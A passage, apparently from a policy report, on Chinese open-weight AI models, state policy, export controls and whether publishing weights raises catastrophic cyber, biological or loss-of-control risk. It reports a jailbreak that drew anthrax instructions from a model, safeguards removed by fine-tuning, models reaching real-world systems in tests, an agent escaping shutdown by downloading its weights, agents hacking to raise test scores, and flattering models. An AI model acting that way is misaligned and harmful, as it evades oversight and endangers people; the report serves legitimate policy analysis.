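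Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, thinks this consensus is largely imagined. Colville's main evidence is a set of standards that China's internet regulator issued in March 2025. These also require red-teaming, for which developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it every month and cover 31 main risks. The list of risks starts with violations of "core socialist values", including "undermining national unity". In a sample question set connected to the standards, advocating human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and some public art counts as a form of extremism.

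Ten of the pledge's 17 signatories contributed to those standards, which had been in preparation since at least February 2024. Colville infers that the same companies meant this kind of red-teaming when they promised it in December 2024.

Colville's standards undermine the red-teaming promise more than any other, though it looks like Singer's best evidence. The promise to disclose what models can and cannot do supports Singer's case, because a government that wants to control what chatbots say can inspect them before approving them and gains little from public disclosure. The line on open-source projects also supports it slightly, because Chinese censors have little control over how people abroad use a downloaded model. The promises on data and infrastructure don't clearly support either side, since any government or bank would want them as ordinary cybersecurity. The absence of red lines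 weakens Singer's case most, because red lines are the part of the Seoul commitments that deals specifically with catastrophe.

Both writers infer more than their evidence allows. Shared wording shows where the drafters found their text, but not what the signatories meant to do. The regulator's standards set out what a company must do to get a chatbot approved in China, but the company can still promise more. Colville acknowledges that some of the 31 risks match international ones. A company can test its models for both pathogen risks and political content, though Chinese law gives it a much stronger reason to test for political content.

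The questions the companies' testers ask would be better evidence than the wording. Colville tried a few questions from outside the companies. In 2025 Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models both deflected a harmless question about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Later that year the China Media Project reported that DeepSeek's R1 had given accurate instructions for producing anthrax when Colville used an old and simple trick. That suggests the models' political training was more thorough than their training against helping with weapons, but the comparison is uneven, because Colville asked the Uyghur question directly and used the trick only for the weapons. A fairer test would use the same trick for both.

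## Why the Chinese state backs open models and where it sets limits

China's government could stop its companies from publishing weights at any time, but so far it has encouraged them to do so. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He ended by asking them to keep improving their measures against "loss of control". The official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (Xi, 2026), contains both passages. Analysts disagree about how much weight to give each.

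### From the 2017 plan to "AI+"

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces the official phrase "open source and openness" to the New Generation AI Development Plan, China's national AI strategy of 2017. The plan's drafters meant open-source development in general and the sharing of advances between industries. They can't have been thinking of model weights, because Google researchers had published the paper behind today's language models only days earlier. In 2023 China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic statement, again included a line encouraging open-source AI.

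DeepSeek's success in January 2025 drew the attention of China's top leaders. Xi and Premier Li Qiang both met its founder, Liang Wenfeng, within weeks, according to *Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). In April the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, held its first study session on AI since 2018. According to a state-media summary, translated by CSET as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi called for better Chinese chips and software, and for new laws and monitoring of AI's risks.

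The State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI+" action plan that August. It encourages universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and teachers' appraisals. A year later, the internet regulator issued a plan for 2026 to 2030 to help digital and AI companies compete abroad. The Trivium China Podcast said this plan also had pointed language about companies behaving badly abroad.

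These documents are endorsements, but it is harder to show that the state pays companies to publish weights. DeepSeek took no outside investment until 2026, so state money can't explain why it released R1. Zhipu raised more than a billion yuan from state-backed investors in Hangzhou in March 2025, but that money supports the company whether its next model is open or closed. The new spending Xi announced in Shanghai was for foreign countries: 5,000 training places over five years, regional cooperation centres, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, suspects even this may fall short because government revenue is tight.

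The state also matters as a customer. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, point out that ministries, banks and the armed forces want to run models offline on classified data, which they can do only if they have the weights. But a private copy of the weights would serve them, like Mistral's customers, just as well as a published one. Meinhardt and colleagues concluded that government support had played a substantial part in the rise of Chinese open models, but that it was not the only cause and was not guaranteed to continue.

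### What Xi paired with openness

Xi mentioned open source in one line, then called for stronger "risk-awareness" and for keeping AI "secure and controllable" through laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He said these measures should prevent malicious use and ensure that AI is "always under human control". He also told other countries not to stretch the idea of national security too far, which Sheehan reads as aimed at the United States.

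Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, sees a familiar party formula in this. In 2014 Xi declared development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development, and China's rules on generative AI commit the state to emphasizing both equally. On this reading, the government admits that the two can conflict but wants both, and hasn't yet decided what to do about open models.

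Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, also thinks the line on open source merely restated existing policy. Much of the speech was a pitch to developing countries, where open models are China's best selling point, so Sheehan expected a stronger endorsement if the leadership was fully committed. Near the end, Xi quoted an old saying that a wise person "adapts to changes". Sheehan suspects Xi was leaving room to change the policy, but admits this may be over-reading.

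The closing words about loss of control can also be read in more than one way. In the 2010s, Chinese officials used "controllable" to mean that the state had control over its technology. Since the early 2020s, some documents have clearly meant human control over AI, while others have used "loss of control" for industrial machinery going wrong. But the phrase "always under human control" is much less ambiguous. Sheehan believes it first appeared in a 2021 ethics document, written by an expert committee that advises the science ministry, and it has been standard since 2023. Xi has therefore endorsed, at least in words, a concern that LeCun and Mensch have called science fiction.

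### What Beijing gains from open releases

Some of the gains are in reputation. DeepSeek showed that China was not as far behind as most people had thought, and Alibaba's Qwen models then put Chinese technology into products around the world. Webster suggests that people who build on these models may think better of China and may also buy its cloud services. Cheap open models also put pressure on American companies' prices, which could appeal to Chinese leaders who resent Washington's chip controls.

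Open release also helps China because the country is short of computing power. Cheung and Wang report that America's four biggest technology firms put at least $350 billion into AI in 2025, against less than $40 billion for their Chinese equivalents combined. Liang told DeepSeek's investors that China had only 5% as much computing power as America. If developers abroad improve a Chinese model on their own machines, China gets some of the benefit without supplying the chips. Chinese chipmakers can also tune their hardware to a model whose weights they have, which reduces AI developers' reliance on Nvidia's software.

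The US government can block chip exports, but in August 2026 it had no legal means of controlling published weights. A US rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it before it took effect. The Chinese legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei wrote that Chinese models could therefore spread worldwide and that American regulators would struggle to stop them. They expect countries that adopt the models to also accept Chinese technical standards and rules, an approach they call "using technology to carry rules".

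Chinese companies have their own reasons to publish their models, so the effect of official encouragement is hard to separate from company strategy. A Zhipu manager told ChinaTalk that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API".

### Why dissent is an unlikely trigger for a clampdown

Webster doubts the prediction, often made by outsiders, that the party will turn against open models once dissidents can use them. Webster's reason is that the government controls the channels dissidents would need to reach people. Anyone who posts on a large Chinese platform passes several identity checks and is under surveillance, so officials could probably trace an AI-assisted campaign. Developers also train some political restrictions into the weights, and the strongest models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity.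 Webster adds that discontent too widespread for the police to contain would threaten the party with or without AI.

The point about hardware is the weakest of these, since a dissident doesn't need a three-trillion-parameter model to write pamphlets and could run a small one on a laptop. But the main argument still holds, because dissidents have always faced greater difficulties than writing pamphlets.

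### Why cyber risk is a likelier one

Webster thinks hacking could change officials' minds about open models. Criminals or foreign adversaries could use a Chinese model against Chinese power stations or banks. If they used it to cause a disaster elsewhere, China might be blamed as it was over Covid. But Webster expects officials to tolerate a good deal first, because Chinese systems are already vulnerable to foreign spies and an attacker needs skill and computing power as well as a model. An engineer at Zhipu similarly told Cheung and Wang that most people can't run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China's security, and that the one country that can, the United States, already has better models.

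That view is convenient for someone at Zhipu, and it is less plausible since Epoch AI's Firefox test, in which Zhipu's GLM-5.3 produced working attacks cheaply.

A demonstration of AI's biological dangers could also alarm the leadership, but Webster notes that instead of banning open weights, officials could require developers to remove dangerous material from the training data or train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Officials may also feel that they have time to react. Several Chinese experts told Webster that American companies, which are about six months ahead, would probably encounter any new danger first, and China could then block its own next release.

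This last argument depends on the length of the lead and on prompt, honest reporting from American companies. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by only about two months, which gives officials very little time to learn of a danger, agree what to do and stop a release. Because the government allowed DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, Webster also infers that officials did not consider them unacceptably risky. But officials may never have measured the risk. Compliance Week describes a Chinese security assessment concerned with the content a model produces. Regulators could extend that assessment to dangerous capabilities if they wrote new standards.

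### Analysts who expect tighter rules soon

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. According to Cheung and Wang, officials also raised treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national-security offence. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) compared the talks to the controls Washington had briefly placed on Anthropic's models in June because of their hacking capabilities. The hosts of the Trivium China Podcast said a clampdown would be "a huge deal", since Chinese models had spread abroad because anyone could download them.

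Mark Witzke, a researcher on US–China technology policy, told Shen (2026) of the South China Morning Post that as open models became nearly as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, China might find them "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form". An article in Lawfare predicted that hackers would use Chinese models in ways that embarrassed the party, and that cyber-safety rules would follow. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) also suggested that limits might now be necessary.

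Witzke and Webster agree about the most likely cause and disagree mainly about how soon the government would act and whether it would have to ban anything. Cheung and Wang describe a compromise between these positions, called "tiered governance". At a meeting convened by a court in May, the law professor Chen Bing proposed that developers only have to register ordinary open technology, that frontier technology face a security assessment and export controls, and that technology central to national security stay closed except in special cases. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish, including any that could help people work out how to make biological or chemical weapons. A major state-funded project supported Huang's research, so the state has also funded arguments against some open releases.

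Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot still published the weights of major models between August and November, but the government produced draft rules that resemble Chen's tiers.

### How the October 2026 draft treats open source

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of technologies that companies may not export or need a licence to export. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a state-media account, says the draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data and from agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban exports of technology that generates malicious code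 and restrict exports of technology that finds software flaws.

How the Chinese state treats a model depends heavily on how the model reaches foreigners. The table is based on *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

| How the technology reaches foreign users | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
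| Already public through an open-source release or academic paper | Outside the controls |
| As a new export of open-source technology | Simplified licensing |
| On a Chinese company's own computing centre abroad | Simplified licensing |
| As another overseas deployment of a model containing restricted technology | Covered by the controls |

Exporters had to start registering certain transfers on the day of the announcement, before the rules were final. Six days later, an account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026), the registration covered both releasing models openly and licensing them for use overseas. The account added that AI companies could carry on selling "as usual", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas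 use* (Stan, 2026).

The Chinese state gives up almost nothing by exempting public technology, because an export ban would achieve little once a model is on Hugging Face. A government can control weights only before publication, and the registrations suggest that open-weight developers have to deal with the government at that stage.

The draft is less clear about dangerous abilities. A general model such as GLM-5.3 can write attack code even though nobody built it to, and officials would have to decide whether the ban covers a successor that can do the same. GLM-5.3 is already public, so the exemption would seem to cover it whatever it can do.

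The commerce ministry gave misuse as one reason for the controls, citing systems that could write and modify malicious software on their own and threaten critical infrastructure. Chinese experts quoted by Global Times put more emphasis on preventing leaks of core technology. An export rule can serve both aims, but it limits who gets a model and does not by itself make the model safer. Loss of control needs other rules because it can begin inside the company that trains the model.

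### The national safety framework

China's main statement on that danger is the AI Safety Governance Framework, from the country's most influential AI standards body. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the 2024 version was closer to a declaration of principles. It mentioned AI developing self-awareness beyond human control only as an extreme scenario.

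Version 2.0 of the framework followed on 15 September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as partly a response to the worldwide spread of open-source models and the arrival of models that reason at length, though it kept the party's focus on "information content risks". Open models make AI easier for everyone to deploy, including people who want to misuse it, and Sheehan quotes a passage warning that misuse could lead to "even catastrophic risks". According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote on the internet regulator's website that the aim had grown from preventing risks to keeping AI under human control, and that the framework was meant to protect humanity's long-term survival.

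The framework is not binding. Compliance Week reports that it grades systems by their intelligence and the scale of their use, and prescribes "circuit breakers", which let people cut off a system that is going wrong. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy can remove the circuit breaker, so this remedy for loss of control works badly on open models, which are also a concern in the framework.

Binding law is even vaguer. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* describes a new legal provision that requires the state to support AI innovation and strengthen its supervision of risks, but sets no detailed duties for companies. China's legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft of an AI law.

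### The bodies that work on catastrophic risk

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI summit, presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing institutions, centred on Tsinghua University. Its leading figures include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the former diplomat Fu Ying and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. Several of its experts have publicly expressed concern about catastrophic risks.

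Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. It doesn't test models itself or impose requirements on developers. Singer's team thinks the government backs it largely because China wants a place in international discussions. They could not establish its exact relationship to the state.

Some of its members do test models, including Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the think tank that announced the 17-company pledge of December 2024. Singer and colleagues report that these tests range from whether a model damages China's image to whether it helps users make dangerous chemicals, and that the quality of the work is sometimes unclear.

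Concordia AI is a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and connects Chinese and foreign researchers. In July 2025 it and Shanghai AI Laboratory published a voluntary Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, with red lines for abilities that developers should treat as intolerable. The 17 companies had left such red lines out of their pledge. But neither organisation can make a company adopt the framework.

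These bodies can't stop DeepSeek or Alibaba from releasing a model. Their influence depends on persuading officials who can, and there is some evidence that this works. Xue Lan chaired the committee behind the 2021 ethics document, and Xi now uses its wording on human control. That wording appeared in a major diplomatic initiative two years after the document, but after five years models still don't have to pass a test based on it before release.

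### Worldview or industrial strategy

Chinese officials share the free-software movement's beliefs that sharing speeds up progress and that nobody should depend on a single owner, though they object mainly to dependence on foreign owners. They say much less about the movement's third belief, that public inspection makes technology safer. At a meeting convened by China's supreme court, the researcher Gu Lingyun called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". This argument is close to the one Mensch makes in Europe, and just as sincere, but it concerns the independence of states. China requires chatbots to pass political tests, which leaves little room for an individual's freedom to run any model for any purpose, the freedom the Open Source Initiative puts first.

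The policy is therefore mostly industrial and diplomatic strategy, presented in the language of open source. Meta and Mistral also act strategically, keeping models closed when it suits them. China's policy could change if its benefits do. For example, if China had enough chips to serve the world from its own data centres, it would have less need for foreigners to run its models and more reason to keep the models closed.

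This also affects which warnings are likely to influence officials. Webster expects them to restrict open releases only when the risks they can't otherwise reduce outweigh the economic and reputational gains. An attack on Chinese hospitals would count heavily, while the same attack elsewhere might count mainly because of the blame China received.

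## Whether releasing weights lowers or raises catastrophic risk

Whether publishing weights makes a catastrophe more likely depends on what the model can do, who downloads it and how quickly everyone else can protect themselves. The effect may differ between hacking and biology, and between misuse and loss of control. It doesn't depend on developers' reasons for publishing, which range from Liang's pride in Chinese engineering to Mensch's fear that Americans could cut off access to AI.

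### How openness could lower the risk

Outsiders can study a downloaded model in ways an API doesn't allow. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best available. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that some of the institute's research also needs access to weights. A closed developer could share its weights privately with trusted researchers, but it would then choose who examines its product.

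Defenders can use downloaded models too. Hugging Face fought off OpenAI's agents in July partly with open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A company under attack can run such a model on its own machines without sending evidence of the break-in to an AI supplier, which is especially useful if the attackers are that supplier's agents.

AI also helps people repair software. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the project behind the Linux operating system's kernel fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. This is evidence that AI helps defenders, but these figures don't separate open models from closed ones, so they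 aren't evidence that publishing weights helps.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting open weights without offering a supervised alternative can backfire by pushing people towards tools nobody can audit. Gomes, an adviser to Brazil's Federal District, cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of AI chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using banned AI tools. These examples show that people get round restrictions, but an attacker can't switch to an open model that nobody has published. Gomes's doubt that any one country can contain these models is more convincing, because if Meta withheld its next one, its users could download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

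### What a developer gives up at release

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI has published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when Casper's team wrote. If that model had the same fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it could not replace the copies people already had.

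The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. It can't notice when someone asks harmless-looking questions that together could help build a weapon, and it can't close that person's account.

Safeguards are no substitute, because users can remove them. Casper and colleagues report that people have already removed them from thousands of open text models. They conclude that enough retraining can defeat any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make removal harder.

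Gomes objects that closed models share this weakness. Researchers have undone a closed model's safety training through the developer's own fine-tuning service for less than 20 cents. But the company that runs such a service can inspect what customers submit, turn some customers away or shut the service down, while an open-weight developer has no such control over weights it has already released.

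AISI says that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". This permanence matters only if the model is dangerous or its developer might be wrong to think it safe. The second possibility is more worrying, because models have become better at recognising tests, which can make the results less reliable.

### Protections that survive a download

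Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in choosing training data and in training, testing, releasing and later tracking models. The best-supported protection is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. An attacker then has to supply the missing knowledge, which is harder than removing a model's refusals.

Filtering training data has had mixed results so far. Some teams have greatly reduced a model's knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, but another found that its filtering did not work on gpt-oss. One filter needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work best for removing a whole scientific field, and poorly for narrow topics or general behaviors such as refusing harmful requests.

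Hacking is a harder case, because exploiting a flaw takes much the same knowledge as repairing it. Casper's team considers it an open question whether filtering can separate the two uses. Moonshot made an early attempt by removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A simpler precaution is to offer a model through an API first and publish the weights later, so that the developer can change its plans if people find unexpected uses. Moonshot waited 12 days between launching K3.1 Pro and publishing its weights, which is long enough to notice an obvious problem but probably not a rare one.

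### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026 AISI estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability. For open models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

The first of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. Eighteen suited a technically trained novice and eight needed an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier.

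The second kind of test used a simulated network with planted weaknesses. In the one AISI describes, called "The Last Ones", a model starts with a foothold in a company network of about 20 machines and has to complete a 32-step attack. AISI thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse.

AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the task results because it has fewer networks than tasks. The networks also have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. But AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The open models were also much cheaper. V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on tasks that both solved every time.

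AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights. The preliminary results (CAISI, 2026) cover The Last Ones and ExploitBench. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack, using 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
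|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws on which the model could run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The Decoder reported the zero for GLM-5.2. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

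K3 was well behind on average, but it completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. CAISI concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended business on its own once someone had given it a way in. An attacker can try many businesses, so K3's average understates how useful occasional success would be. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar pattern, in which K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on one set of challenges, where GLM-5.2 had solved nothing, but K3 had no confirmed success on a harder set.

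Moonshot still published the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported. In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI later found could turn Firefox patches into working attacks. The targets (Firefox and Chrome) and the tests differed, but this open model had probably passed the stage at which K3 failed.

The lag gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to look for holes in their own systems before anyone can download a model that finds the same holes. On 1 December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test, which contains no planted flaw. If those models were newly released and the July lag still held, an open model would match them between April and July 2027. This is only a rough guide, because AISI warned that its estimate doesn't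 predict whether open models will repeat the sudden jumps closed models made in spring 2026.

### How small additions become a large total

Defenders of open models often appeal to marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond that posed by tools already available. This is sensible because publishing a model does no extra harm if it gives attackers nothing new.

Judging releases this way becomes a problem when many developers do it one after another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 groups attempt a catastrophic attack over a decade and that, without open models, each has a 0.10% chance of success. Ten developers then publish a model each, and every model adds 0.04 percentage points to that chance. A rule allows any release that adds no more than 0.05 points to the risk from models already public.

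| Models released | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Added by the latest model | Added by all models | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | – | – | 10% |
| 1 | 0.14% | 0.04 points | 0.04 points | 13% |
| 2 | 0.18% | 0.04 points | 0.08 points | 16% |
| 5 | 0.30% | 0.04 points | 0.20 points | 26% |
| 10 | 0.50% | 0.04 points | 0.40 points | 39% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds. All ten models pass, and the chance of a catastrophe in the decade rises from 10% to 39%. If the rule had used the world before the first release as the baseline for every model, the second model would have failed, because the first two together raise *p* by 0.08 percentage points.

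That fixed comparison also has a flaw, because once ten models are public, blocking an eleventh that only matches the tenth protects nobody. Marginal risk is a good measure of what one release changes, but it is not a basis for deciding how much total risk to accept. No single developer is responsible for the total, so limiting it would require agreement among companies, and probably among governments. Nobody can lower the total by recalling models already released.

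Any rule that measures uplift against models already released has this weakness, including the part of Meta's framework that lets the comparison group use existing AI. The result also depends on which existing models the group can use. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's tasks, but Anthropic can monitor and ban Opus users. A study that treated the two as equally available to an attacker would underestimate the uplift from publishing GLM-5.2.

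### What attackers did with open models in 2026

Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks traced one campaign to a person who seems to have worked alone. According to IANS Research's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026), the attacker tried Claude and other models, settled on DeepSeek with a free AI agent program, and used it against 460 targets, mostly in China and neighbouring countries. The agent exploited known flaws.

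Artex, a free program that a Chinese security engineer released in August 2026, made such campaigns much easier. It can direct almost any language model through a break-in with little human help. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The engineer took Artex down after criminals began using it, but copies and modified versions still circulate. A developer that tested a model in July could not have known what the model would be able to do with Artex in September, and could not have withdrawn the weights if they were already public.

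The victims have included South Korean and Japanese financial institutions. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 6 December that officials had tied Artex to break-ins at both agencies. The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models were by far the most common in the copies of Artex that attackers controlled. It attributed this to the models' ability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards.

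It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without published weights. Artex also works with Claude and GPT, and attackers may have paid for DeepSeek's API instead of running the model themselves. Amazon found groups that stole login keys for AI services and used those services to search for more keys. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November the NCSC blamed the fall in attackers' costs on free hacking programs combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Closed models had also helped criminals before then, including the hackers who used Claude for spying in 2025, but a company can cut off a thief it finds using its API.

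The NCSC also found no new kinds of weakness in these attacks and said ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The attacks are good evidence that AI makes hacking faster and cheaper, and fair evidence that open models contribute to this. They are weak evidence of catastrophic risk, since none came close to causing a catastrophe.

### Whether many holders check one another

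Zuckerberg argues in his essay that safety comes from a balance among many holders of powerful AI. This balance works only if attackers expect to fail or be punished. The threat of punishment can deter states and large companies, because they have a lot to lose and can be found. It does little to deter an anonymous hacker, and none of the people Artex recruited to hacking needed to care about their reputation.

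The balance then depends on whether defenders can stop an attack, and having the same model as the attacker isn't enough for that. In September, Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued that attackers can hand far more of their work to AI than defenders can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He explained that an attacker's agent gets a clear signal when a break-in works, so it can improve by trial and error on its own. A defender's agent has no equally clear sign of success, and it works on live systems, where a mistaken repair can shut down the business it is protecting, so a person has to weigh its actions.

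Some defences don't need to wait for a person. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the FBI wants companies to revoke stolen passwords and isolate infected machines automatically, then review the decision afterwards. These steps are easy to reverse, which is one factor the NCSC tells defenders to consider before automating. The attacker's advantage may therefore shrink, but Chismon expects that to take time and research.

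Publishing weights also spreads power less evenly than proponents of the argument assume. Gomes cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters, and China about 15%. If two groups download the same model, the one with a hundred times as many chips can run a hundred times as many agents.

The argument for release is strongest if one laboratory alone has a model that could break into almost anything, because outsiders would struggle to defend themselves or even to check what the laboratory was doing. An open model that arrives a few months later would limit how long that advantage lasts. But the sooner it arrives, the less time hospitals and banks have to repair their systems before others can use it to attack them. Whether the monopoly or the earlier release is more dangerous depends on how the laboratory behaves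 and how fast the repairs go.

### Where defence can keep pace

Software defenders have one large advantage, which is that they can easily copy a repair to millions of machines. They can also find holes with the same models that attackers use. After a difficult period, widely used programs could end up safer than they are now. That is less likely for old equipment in a power station or a small clinic, which may go years without an update. Attackers can also learn from the repairs where to look, as the Firefox attacks showed.

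Defending against a new disease takes much longer than updating software. Scientists have to identify the disease, develop a vaccine or treatment, test it, manufacture it and get it to billions of people. AI may speed up the first steps, but testing and manufacturing still take time, and the disease can spread in the meantime. Giving everyone the same model doesn't help defenders much if they need a year to respond to an attack that took weeks to prepare.

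A biological attacker faces obstacles that a hacker doesn't, because making a pathogen takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can control some of these. AI may be lowering the skill barrier. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models already outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment has failed. AISI says its cyber results can't be applied to other abilities, so they don't show how far open models trail closed ones in biology.

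The two fields also differ in what a developer can do before release. Removing hacking knowledge from a model takes a tool away from defenders, who need it every day. Far fewer people have a legitimate need for detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens, and filtering has worked better in biology. General claims that openness is safe or dangerous are therefore too broad to guide release decisions. A developer could reasonably publish a model that is good at finding software flaws, after giving defenders time to use it, and still refuse to publish one that gives real help with biological weapons.

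### Why loss of control is a different question

The arguments so far concern deliberate misuse, which is the only catastrophic danger that release can affect if LeCun is right that AI will not escape human control. If he is wrong, release also affects the risk of losing that control.

Keeping weights private doesn't prevent loss of control, which can begin inside the company that trains the model. In summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security tests, as Martin noted in September. The developers had possession of the models at the time. Releasing weights could even help, because outside researchers can then look for deception or hidden goals that the developer has missed or would prefer not to disclose.

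Public weights, though, make a problem much harder to stop once it starts, because thousands of operators would each have to notice it and shut down their own copies. Some would have weaker sandboxes than OpenAI's, and some might not want to shut their copies down. An agent trying to survive a shutdown could also download its weights from a public website, whereas a closed model would have to steal its own from a guarded server.

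Having many holders doesn't necessarily help either, because they may not be independent. If half the world's businesses run versions of the same open model, they may all share a flaw that nobody found before release. Casper and colleagues also warn that one of the many people who modify and republish open models can plant harmful behaviour in a version that others then use.

Filtering pathogen data out of training does not stop an agent from breaking into another company to improve its test score. Before publishing the weights, a developer worried about that behavior would need evidence of how the model acts when it works on long tasks with tools and no supervision.

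## What the developers pledge, test and publish

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included open-weight developers from the United States (Meta), France (Mistral) and China (Zhipu, now Z.ai).

Each company promised to define the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below that level, and not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't. The commitments don't exempt open-weight models. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework covering these points before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

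Meta published its framework a week before that summit. Mistral and Z.ai missed the deadline and still had not published one by 3 June 2026, the cut-off for evidence in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed, had not published one either, so signing made no visible difference to whether Mistral and Z.ai published a framework.

Meta published a framework as promised but later loosened it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers found that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Companies that never wrote a framework avoid this criticism, which gives them a small, perverse advantage.

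### Newer pledges in Washington and Paris

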